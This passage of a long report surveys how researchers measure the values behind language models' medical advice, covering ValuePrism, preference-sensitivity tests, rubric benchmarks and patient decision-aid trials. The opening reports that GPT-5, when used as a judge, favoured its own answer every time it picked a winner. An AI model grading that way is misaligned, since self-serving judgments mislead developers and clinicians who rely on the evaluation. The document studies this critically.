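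Physicians' time is expensive, so developers are tempted to have another language model judge the answers. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared such judges with the unanimous verdicts of two clinicians. On spine cases, the clinicians preferred a small specialised model to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 85.6% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. When GPT-5 was the judge, it chose its own answer every time it picked a winner. On obesity cases, all the automated judges, including GPT-5, agreed with the clinicians 72 to 80% of the time, so a judge that works well in one specialty can fail badly in another.

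## How are the values in a language model's medical advice measured?

Zhao and colleagues published the value their program assigned to a death, −60, but a language model has no such number to look up. When it recommends surgery over radiation, some view about survival and speech has affected the answer. Probably nobody wrote that view down, so researchers have to infer it from the advice.

Training partly determines a model's default orientation, meaning the recommendations it tends to make without information about the patient's preferences. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 would have a default recommendation for the 14-year-old boy with a borderline growth hormone level. This default reflects the text the model learned from and a later stage in which hired people write example answers and rank the model's own. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI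 model.

Instructions can also change the advice, as when Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as the boy's doctor, insurer or parents. But this demonstration used a single case, so it does not show how often or how much a role changes the advice.

### Fifty dilemmas with two defensible answers

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a test that measures the priorities behind a language model's medical advice. One of its 50 cases concerns a girl born at 25 weeks of pregnancy, who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive intensive care, but perhaps with severe disability and lasting dependence on medical care. Doctors must decide today whether to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Her parents want everything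 continued, but several clinicians worry that the procedures have become disproportionate. The law and hospital policy allow either course.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, kept 50, and edited 24 of those. Two physicians had to approve each case that was kept. Physicians often rejected drafts because medical evidence settled the question or because it was clear who had the right to decide, so the test largely leaves out simple refusals by patients with capacity and cannot show whether a model would respect them.

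For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Promoting a principle counts as +1, violating it as −1 and no effect as 0. Subtracting one option's tags from the other's gives a difference, d, between −2 and +2 for each principle. In every case at least two of the differences have opposite signs, so any choice gives something up. The method then fits four weights to a decision-maker's choices:

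log-odds of choosing option 1 = w(A) × d(A) + w(B) × d(B) + w(N) × d(N) + w(J) × d(J)

This is the logit model from choice experiments, with ethical principles in place of attributes such as survival. A final step turns the weights into a value profile, percentages that add up to 100 and describe the decision-maker's relative priorities across the cases. Each principle's percentage is proportional to e^(w/0.262), where w is its weight. Chandak and colleagues chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

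This step makes modest differences in weight look large. GPT-5.2's profile has 67.6% for beneficence and 6.1% for autonomy, a ratio of 11 to one, but the underlying weights differ by only 0.63. If one option promotes beneficence, the other promotes autonomy, and nothing else is at stake, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 would choose beneficence about 65% of the time. For the physicians' pooled profile, with 28.6% for beneficence and 43.7% for autonomy, the prediction is about 47%. If each option also violates the principle that the other promotes, the predictions are 78% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for the physicians.

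A profile also shows only relative priorities. Someone who tossed a coin in every case would tend to have four weights near zero and a profile of about 25% for each principle, the same profile as someone who cared strongly and equally about all four.

### Steady models and divided physicians

In January 2026 the researchers gave each case to 12 language models ten times, instructing them to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one option. Twenty-five American physicians also answered every case once. They often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% chose the same option. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The models were about as consistent in the cases that divided physicians as in the others.

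Part of this contrast arises because the 25 answers came from 25 people, while each model's ten answers came from a single model. A physician who saw the same case ten times might answer just as consistently. A fairer conclusion is that asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

The models discussed both options before recommending one, and their written answers covered an average of 86% of the principles at stake, counting both options equally. Even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose, the ten models they could still test recommended one of the options in about 99% of answers.

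The models' priorities differed a good deal:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
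| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Chandak and colleagues compared how far each model's profile was from the pooled physicians' profile with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covers 95% of physicians. The other four (Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

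The distance test understates how unusual the models are on autonomy. Individual physicians' figures for autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%, and six of the 12 models were below the lowest physician. Two of these six, GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, still passed the test because it combines all four principles into one distance.

Each physician gave 50 answers, compared with 500 from each model, so the physicians' profiles contain more chance variation. This widens the range of physician profiles, making it easier for a model to fall inside it. When an alternative analysis pulled the physicians' profiles towards their average, four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had at least an 85% probability of being outside the range. The finding that most models resemble some physician is therefore less certain than the finding that several give autonomy little weight.

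### How firm are the profiles?

The profiles depend on the tags, which are judgments. For example, removing the newborn's breathing tube could be tagged as violating beneficence because it gives up a chance of survival, or as promoting it because it ends her suffering. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of tags, and the physicians matched the original tags on 70%. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated that principle.

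When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the new tags, about 59 of the 66 pairs of models stayed in the same order by distance from the physicians. But the most important principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two.

This was also a fairly mild test. The researchers replaced a tag only when a majority of the new ratings favoured a different one, which happened for 38 of 400 tags. Those changes were enough to reorder the priorities of ten models. The eight physicians had also helped to build or approve the original test, so outsiders might have disagreed more. The results reasonably support the claim that GPT-5.2's choices were further from these physicians' choices than Gemini 3 Pro's were, but telling a hospital that a particular model ranks justice above nonmaleficence would be rash.

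Results can also change when a new version of a model is released. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the test on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in only six of the 50 cases, but its percentage for autonomy roughly doubled to 12.0% and its percentage for justice fell from 14.2% to 5.9%. These changes put the model just inside the physicians' range.

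Most of the models in these studies now have successors. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* dates GPT-5.2 to December 2025, and the company has since released the models described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also out of date, and Chandak and colleagues had already switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one of their checks. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4, which is older still. Because the results describe particular versions, the methods will probably remain useful for longer than the reported numbers.

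### Does advice change when the patient states a preference?

A model with an unsuitable default may do little harm if it changes its advice once the patient explains what she wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models do this, using two cases adapted from the notes of American care workers. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions. One was a control with no stated preference, and each of the others added a statement, such as that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life. These 12 statements covered six kinds of preference, with two opposite statements for each. Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

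Each model recommended a treatment and rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Its rating on the control version is its default orientation. The sensitivity index is the average change in the rating after a stated preference, divided by four, the largest change the scale allows.

| | Default rating | Sensitivity index | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
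| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The last column gives how often the rating moved the way the preference implied, for the eight statements with an obvious direction. In every trial with a stated preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged it. Yet their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. (The paper also describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which does not fit its own index. A change of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of four is 13% to 27%.)

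A small change in the rating can be appropriate. Claude's default rating was 2, so a patient's preference for gentler treatment could lower it by only one point, for an index of 0.25. If the default already suited her, the rating should not have changed. Some preferences also have little to do with how aggressive a treatment is. Statements about autonomy changed the ratings least, but a patient who wants to make her own decisions may need a longer list of options rather than milder treatment.

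The ratings are a more serious weakness because the models produced them. Claude might give a 2 to a treatment that GPT-5.2 rates 4, in which case their defaults differ partly because they use the scale differently. A model could also change the treatment it recommends without changing its rating, or the reverse. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one, with 20 to 30 cases and clinicians who judge the recommendations without knowing which model made them.

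Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of preferences, using only the cardiology case. Asking it to score each treatment against several criteria, or to disclose its default orientation before and after reading the preference, raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, a difference of one statement out of eight. The model became slightly less sensitive to preferences when asked to list the patient's values before reasoning. None of these differences was statistically significant.

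ValuePrism includes a check that does not rely on self-ratings. Chandak and colleagues reversed one value-laden phrase at a time, for example by changing which treatment the patient preferred, and counted how often three models changed their recommendation. The models changed it in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original case and less than 9% when they only reworded it. This suggests that the models were responding to the meaning of the text. The recommendation still stayed the same after about three-quarters of the reversals, which is partly reasonable because everything else in the case still counted. The average does not show how often the models overrode a patient's new wish.

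### When average agreement hides a trade-off

Another approach compares a model's judgments with a formula experts have already agreed on. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) does this for type 1 diabetes, in which patients depend on insulin. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can make a person confused or unconscious within minutes. Too little causes high glucose, which damages the eyes and kidneys over years. Treatment that reduces one problem often makes the other more likely.

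The researchers showed five commercial language models pairs of glucose-monitor summaries for imaginary patients and asked which patient had better control. They turned the answers into a ranking and compared it with the Glycemia Risk Index. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, the index is based on how 330 clinicians ranked two-week recordings from 225 adults. Newer models agreed with the index more closely than older ones. But when the researchers varied the summaries, the models sometimes weighted mildly low and mildly high glucose differently from the index.

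A ranking can agree well on average and still contain such a difference. Suppose an expert index counts each percentage point of time with low glucose as three times as bad as a point with high glucose, while a model counts them equally:

| | Time low | Time high | Expert index | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2% | 20% | 26 | 22 |
| Patient B | 6% | 10% | 28 | 16 |
| Patient C | 10% | 45% | 75 | 55 |

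Both scores rank patient C last by a wide margin. If most pairs include a patient like C, the two rankings will agree most of the time. They differ on A and B, where one patient has more lows and the other more highs. Adjusting an insulin dose often involves the same trade-off.

The expert index predicts how clinicians would rank recordings, not how the patient would. Researchers still need to establish how well it predicts long-term complications. A man who drives a lorry and lives alone may want to avoid lows even more than the clinicians did, while a woman who is already losing her sight may accept more of them.

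### Rubrics written by physicians

The best-known tests of medical language models contain values, although they are not designed to measure them. OpenAI's HealthBench, introduced in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. Another language model checks the answer against the rubric.

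The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that answers from two April 2025 OpenAI models scored higher than physicians' own. LLMReference's *HealthBench* tracks later results and lists three models with scores from 55.8 to 57.0 in June 2026, adjusted so that long answers gain no advantage. A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, covers questions clinicians bring to ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and research. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

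These scores are useful evidence of medical quality. But as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, most such systems add up weighted checklist items, so the points work like the weights in any other objective. Imagine a rubric for a woman who asks how to treat her cancer of the larynx:

- The answer gives the chance of survival for both treatments (8 points).
- It explains how each treatment affects speech (6 points).
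- It makes a clear recommendation (5 points).
- It asks how much her voice matters to her (3 points).

An answer that does everything except ask about her voice scores 19 out of 22, or 86%. One that asks but makes no clear recommendation scores 77%. Swapping the point values for asking and recommending would reverse the order. A developer who trains a model to score well on many such rubrics will teach it to put recommending ahead of asking, although no physician may have intended that.

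Rubrics also tend to remove disagreement. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in *HealthBench Professional*. If 60% of all physicians favour one option in a dilemma, a majority of three chosen at random will favour the other about 35% of the time. The finished rubric contains a single standard and doesn't show that many physicians would have written a different one. ValuePrism keeps each physician's answer, so readers can see where physicians disagreed.

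The wording of the criteria also leaves room for judgment. *ExecRubrics* gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which someone still has to interpret. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the grader can judge whether an answer meets a criterion, but it does not show that the criterion deserves its points.

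Standards also differ between countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, notes that HealthBench is in English and does not cover guidelines specific to China. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of its 30 criteria. Physicians calibrated that minimum, so the score also depends on their judgment of what is good enough.

### Are physicians the right yardstick?

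Physicians are a sensible choice for deciding which options are medically reasonable. A model that differed sharply from every physician on a drug dose, for example, would probably be wrong. Unlike most patients, physicians have also seen what happens to people after difficult decisions.

Physicians' judgments are a weaker standard for a model when the options are reasonable and the disagreement is about values. A model that perfectly matched the physicians in the breast cancer survey by Vaz-Luis and colleagues would have misjudged many of the patients. The ValuePrism physicians were also volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and may not even represent American doctors.

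A model's distance from physicians also doesn't show in which direction it differs from them. A model that gave autonomy 90% of the weight would be far from the pooled profile, as GPT-5.2 is, but patients with unusual wishes would fare very differently with the two models. Low weight on autonomy is worrying mainly because a patient's stated wish is the best protection against a system that has misjudged her other goals.

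Even a perfect match on the four principles would leave much of the patient's problem unsolved. In the larynx example, beneficence alone does not determine whether a longer life or a working voice is better for the patient. A physician who labels surgery as promoting beneficence has already made that judgment for her. A value profile describes how a model weighs the patient's wishes against her supposed good, but not how she weighs survival against speech.

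Researchers can choose other standards for comparison. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares leading models with people's judgments about who should receive a kidney, including how often people are undecided, and finds that the models differ from people. A developer could also ask patients who have faced a decision to answer ValuePrism's cases, and use their answers as the standard.

The choice of yardstick also depends on what a model should do when people disagree. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims, which they called kinds of pluralism:

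- An answer presents the full range of reasonable views.
- A user can steer the model towards a particular set of values.
- The model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's.

The tests described here suggest that models do fairly well at presenting a range of views, respond only partly to steering, and do not match the variety among physicians. This last shortcoming matters little for an individual patient, because matching a population is more useful for predicting survey results than for giving advice. Suppose 55 of 100 patients would be better off with treatment A and 45 with treatment B. A model that recommended A to 55 patients and B to 45, without knowing each patient's priorities, would suit about 50. Recommending A to everyone would suit 55, and following each patient's own priorities could suit all 100.

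Steering matters most to patients, but it can also work against them. A hospital, an insurer or the company that sells the software can give a model instructions that the patient never sees. In the growth hormone case, GPT-4 could be steered to argue for the position of either the boy's parents or his insurer.

### One default for many patients

In July 2026, OpenAI began offering American users a service that can draw on their medical records (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). It also sells a version for health professionals, and in November it announced improved clinical answers (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). A patient and her doctor could therefore consult models from the same company, perhaps with similar defaults. If they do, the doctor's review is a less independent check than it seems.

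The models in the ValuePrism study differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually consults only one model. Chandak and colleagues warn that a hospital or company that relies on a single model could create what they call a deployment monoculture, in which every patient gets the same pattern of advice.

A single default does not necessarily give more patients unsuitable advice. In the example above, a model that favours treatment A suits 55 patients, while doctors who were split 55 to 45 and ignored their patients' wishes would suit only about 50. But the model gives all 45 patients who want treatment B the same unsuitable recommendation, and asking again rarely helps. With varied doctors, each of them would have a fair chance of finding one who recommends B. If the default favours B instead, the model suits only 45 patients, and the developer's mistake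 is repeated wherever the model is used.

Uniform advice has advantages too. Cutler and colleagues traced much of the regional variation in American end-of-life spending to doctors' beliefs, and few patients would want their care to depend on where they live. Correcting a faulty default everywhere with one update is also much easier for a developer than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. These advantages depend on somebody detecting the fault. These tests do not measure how far the advice changes real decisions.

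One possible safeguard is to consult several models with different value profiles. If they disagree, the doctor learns that the decision depends on values. Taking a majority vote would hide this disagreement and create another default, and the developer would have to choose which models to include. Showing the disagreement to the doctor and patient would be more useful.

### Labels for a model's values

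*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI*, proposes that medical AI systems carry "Values In the Model" labels. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the work as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. Basu compares the labels to nutrition labels. They would state, for example, whether a system tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether its developer tuned it to save money.

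The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so the patient couldn't detect the financial motive from the advice alone. A label could disclose that motive if the developer filled it in honestly.

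Other parts of the label would come from tests. In one test case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Clinicians split 53% to 47% in favour of preventing harm, and 14 language models were also divided. The proposal is to build a large library of such cases, collect answers from clinicians, patients, insurers and others, and report how closely each system matches each group. This would clearly improve on comparing systems with physicians alone.

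A label would be harder to keep accurate than a list of ingredients. OpenAI's two versions, about six months apart, had different profiles. Basu found that GPT-5.2 rated its advice a full point more aggressive in the cardiology case than in the oncology case. He suggests separate labels for each medical field, although one case per field is very little evidence. A hospital's own instructions can also change a model's advice, so the label would have to describe the product in use, not just the model. If the test cases become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident.

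The evidence from ValuePrism is also a reason not to put percentages on a label. A figure such as "Autonomy 12%" is less precise than it looks because it depends on contestable tags and a formula that exaggerates differences. Counts of choices would be easier to understand and check. For instance, a label could report how many times out of 50 the system recommended something other than what the patient wanted, and list the cases.

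Filling in such labels would require far more data than 25 volunteers can provide. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect it and uses triage, the decision about which patient to treat first, to show why the need is urgent. The project's Clinical Decision Dynamics Study would record what people decide and what they think they ought to decide in many clinical situations, from both lay and professional points of view. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) had already used triage choices between two patients to probe a model's values without assuming that it has one consistent ranking.

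The lay answers would be the most valuable part, since existing tests rely so heavily on physicians. Most would probably still come from people imagining somebody else's illness, and any triage cases would involve choosing between patients, which is a different problem from one patient choosing between treatments. A survey of thousands of people could help a developer pick a reasonable default for an unconscious patient with no known wishes. If the patient can speak, the survey would be most useful for identifying which question to ask her.

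## What can studies with patients and clinicians show that other tests cannot?

Test cases show only what a system recommends. Whether a patient gets a treatment that suits her also depends on what she tells the system, how she understands its answer, and what she and her doctor then do. Researchers can observe these steps only by studying people using the software, which is the fifth rung of Zhao's evidence ladder.

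### Language models alone and with users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much users affect the results. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home, and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose one of five responses, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

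| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using language models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

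In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Dullabh and colleagues cite other evidence that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

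Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and today's much stronger models may be better at asking for missing facts. But a higher score for the model alone would not show that they are. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a problem while its users scored below 20% on the same problem. Results from simulated patients also poorly predicted how real people did.

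Doctors had agreed on the right response to every problem in this study. But when a decision depends on a patient's preferences, she has to convey her priorities as well as her symptoms, and researchers have no agreed answer to check the result against.

### Measures for decisions without a right answer

Researchers mostly judge such decisions by five measures:

- Knowledge is a patient's score on questions about the options and their risks.
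- Decisional conflict is how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported she feels about the choice.
- Decision regret is how much she later wishes she had chosen differently.
- Values concordance is the match between the option she receives and what she says matters most.
- Goal-concordant care applies the same idea to the overall aim of care in serious illness, such as living longer or being comfortable.

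A patient can do well on the first two and still get a treatment that does not suit her. Regret depends partly on luck. Two women might choose a knee replacement for the same good reasons, and only the one who gets an infection may regret it.

Concordance comes closest to what matters, but it is harder to calculate than it sounds. *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, the plan for a trial on knee replacement, counts a decision as concordant if the patient's values match whether he had surgery by the final assessment. Researchers must decide what counts as a match. Suppose a man rates lasting pain relief 9 out of 10 and avoiding the risks of surgery 7. If the highest rating decides, surgery matches his values. If the questionnaire also asks about avoiding a long recovery, which he rates 8, and the researchers add up the ratings, the total is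 15 against surgery and 9 for it, so forgoing surgery matches his values.

The same operation on the same man is therefore concordant under one rule and discordant under the other. A concordance score contains weights, as does the objective it is supposed to check. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking him which treatment he wants, but then they learn only whether he got what he asked for.

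### What decision aids achieve

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that explains the options and helps patients think about what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024), combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

| Outcome | Result compared with usual care |
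|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Accurate sense of the risks | 1.94 times as many patients |
| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as many patients |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower |
| Conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer patients |
| Regret | No clear difference |

Using an aid during the consultation added only about a minute and a half. These are good results for inexpensive tools, but the evidence on matching choices to patients' values is weaker than the rest. Only 21 of the trials contributed to that result, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in it, compared with high confidence in the others.

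Better knowledge could also account for part of the gain. Suppose a trial defines success as a patient being well informed and getting a treatment that matches her values. The aid raises the share of patients who are well informed from 50% to 87.5%, but 80% get a matching treatment with or without it. If being well informed is unrelated to getting a matching treatment, the success rate rises from 40% to 70%, or 1.75 times as high, even though the share of patients with a matching treatment hasn't changed.

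### Trials of AI-based aids

*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) describes an early trial with 129 patients in Texas who were considering a knee replacement for advanced arthritis. All received educational material. The AI group also answered questions about their preferences and received a personal estimate of the benefits and risks of surgery. Their decision process scored 68.9 out of 100 for quality, compared with 48.8 in the control group. This score reflects, for example, whether the surgeon discussed alternatives and asked what the patient wanted. Treatment matched the patient's stated choice for 58 of 69 patients in the AI group and 44 of 60 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

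*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the same team, with 201 patients. This time concordance was clearly higher with the AI aid, at 91% compared with 76%. The aid asked patients about pain relief, recovery time and surgical risk, but the concordance measure relied only on a single question about which treatment the patient wanted.

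The regret scores illustrate the problem with luck. Three months after the consultation, the groups had similar regret and similar knee scores. At six to nine months, the AI group had less regret (18.2 compared with 27.2) but also much better knee scores (69.5 out of 100 compared with 47.0), so they may have regretted less only because they were in less pain.

The improvement in their knees is hard to explain. About 25% of the AI group and 15% of the control group had a knee replacement. Even if each extra operation had added 50 points, the AI group's average would have risen by only five points, not 22. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment. But the two surgeons knew who had used it, and one had helped to develop it, so they may have treated those patients differently. Settling this would require a trial at other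 clinics.

*Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 367 men in Taiwan who were deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. All watched a video, received counselling and rated their concerns. Half then saw a computer's prediction of their "most likely choice", which was either to accept screening or to reconsider or refuse it. Staff presented this as a second opinion, although the program was trained to predict what similar men chose, not what was good for them.

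The men who saw a prediction reported less decisional conflict. Part of that result was almost guaranteed, because the scale partly measures whether patients had enough advice, and only this group had received the extra advice.

Lin and colleagues also concluded that the predictions strongly influenced what men chose. Of the men told that they would probably accept screening, 50.7% did so, compared with 24.2% of the control group. But these men were selected because the program predicted they would accept, so they might have accepted more often even without being told. Comparing everyone in each group is fairer. Of all the men given a prediction, 29.7% accepted, and the difference from the control group's 24.2% could easily be chance. The predictions might still have pushed some men towards screening and others away from it. The researchers could check this by running the program on the control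 group's answers to the same questions and comparing men in the two groups who had the same prediction.

Trials of chatbots have given mixed results:

- Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, found that using ChatGPT before or after a clinic visit made no difference to decisional conflict among 125 patients, who had little conflict to begin with.
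- Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, reported that patients who used a chatbot before seeing a surgeon were clearer about their values, but the preliminary analysis covered only 51 people.
- *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (2026) reported less conflict and regret in a pilot trial that was too small to be conclusive.

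Studies without a control group can make a decision aid look more effective than it is. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* (2026) reports that average decisional conflict among 880 users of a German online aid fell from 37.5 to 20.1 after they used it, but a large randomised trial of the same aid had found no effect after four weeks. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* (2026), conflict fell from 56.6 to 9.9 among patients who received only the usual counselling, and adding the decision aid did not reduce it further.

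### When advice changes the preference

Even a randomised trial can give a misleading figure for concordance if the advice changes what patients want. Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, asked 201 people, mostly German students, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. For most people with this injury, surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well. Participants read about both and stated a preference. They then watched a video in which a physician recommended one, chosen at random, and stated their preference again. On average, preferences moved towards the treatment the physician recommended.

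These participants had no real injury, but Meinhardt and colleagues also describe a study by Scherr and colleagues of patients with prostate cancer. In that study, the physician's recommendation had more influence than the patient's own preference, and the recommendation depended mainly on age and biopsy results rather than on what the patient wanted.

Suppose 100 patients have read about both treatments, and 60 prefer surgery while 40 prefer physiotherapy. Software recommends surgery to all of them, 25 of the 40 change their minds, and everyone gets the treatment they now prefer. Concordance, the share of patients who get the treatment they prefer, is 100% if researchers ask about preferences after the advice, but 75% if they use the earlier answers. If 90% of similar patients would have received their original choice without the software, the software raised concordance by 10 points on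 the first measure and lowered it by 15 on the second. Software can therefore score perfectly on the first measure by giving everyone the same advice and persuading them to take it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models shifted people's views on UK policy 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence. In the policy conversations, the models' advantage seemed to come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive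 than debaters who had received extra coaching.

A conversation's persuasiveness depended more closely on how many claims it contained than on how many of them were accurate. A medical chatbot that answers every question with a page of points in favour of surgery might therefore persuade patients to have it, even if nobody intended that.

These models had instructions to persuade, and the topics were political or charitable. Patients may hold firmer views about their own lives than about government policy. After a median of ten months, the models' effect on people's views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even temporary persuasion is serious in medicine, because a patient may have an irreversible treatment, such as a knee replacement, before their old preference returns.

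### Measuring values before the advice and after the outcome

Researchers could reduce this problem by asking patients what matters to them after they have learned the facts but before anyone recommends a treatment. If a woman decides against surgery when she learns how often it causes infections, she has corrected a mistake, but scoring her treatment against her earlier view would count that as a failure. Meinhardt and colleagues asked in this order, so they could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the facts.

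Measuring patients' preferences early also has limits. Even basic information can steer people, as the experiments with chances of living and dying showed. Patients who have just stated a preference may stick to it to seem consistent, which would make the advice look less influential than it usually is. Some patients have no settled preference yet, and good advice may help them form one, so a change of mind is not necessarily harmful. Researchers should ask patients why they changed their minds. A patient who learns they would be off work for three months has a better reason than one swayed by the software's confident tone, provided the three-month estimate is correct.

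Researchers also need to ask again after patients have lived with the result, because patients cannot say what it is like until then. But people adapt to disabilities and like to think that they chose well, so low regret does not prove that the treatment was the right one. Patients also know only the treatment they had, and those who died cannot answer. A randomised comparison removes some of these problems, because good and bad luck should be about equally common in both groups. But if the software leads more patients to choose a treatment with a higher risk of death, the follow-up will miss more of the patients who had the worst outcomes.

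### Patients who put comfort first

Seriously ill patients differ greatly in how well their care matches their goals. In a 2020 thesis, *Patient-reported receipt of goal-concordant care among seriously ill outpatients*, Modes analysed the answers of 405 American outpatients to two questions. The first, similar to the question for dialysis patients described earlier, asked whether they currently put longer life or comfort first. The second asked which of the two best described their current care.

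| | Put longer life first (87 patients) | Put comfort first (318 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Care matches the goal | 86% | 51% |
| Care has the opposite aim | 2% | 21% |
| Unsure what the care aims at | 12% | 28% |

The *SUPPORT* study found a similar gap among hospital patients decades earlier: care matched the goals of 86% of those who wanted a longer life and 41% of those who wanted comfort. Modes suggests that clinicians who do not know a patient's goal fall back on extending life. This suits patients who want a longer life even if nobody asks them, but patients who want comfort depend on somebody finding out. Software trained to maximise survival would also default to extending life.

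The share of patients whose care matches their goal depends heavily on whom the researchers count. Modes reports a match for 58% of patients, but this leaves out another 121 who were unsure of their goal. Counting them as unmatched would lower the figure to about 45%. Leaving out everyone who was unsure what their care aimed at would raise it to about 77%. A hospital could therefore appear to improve just by changing which patients it counts.

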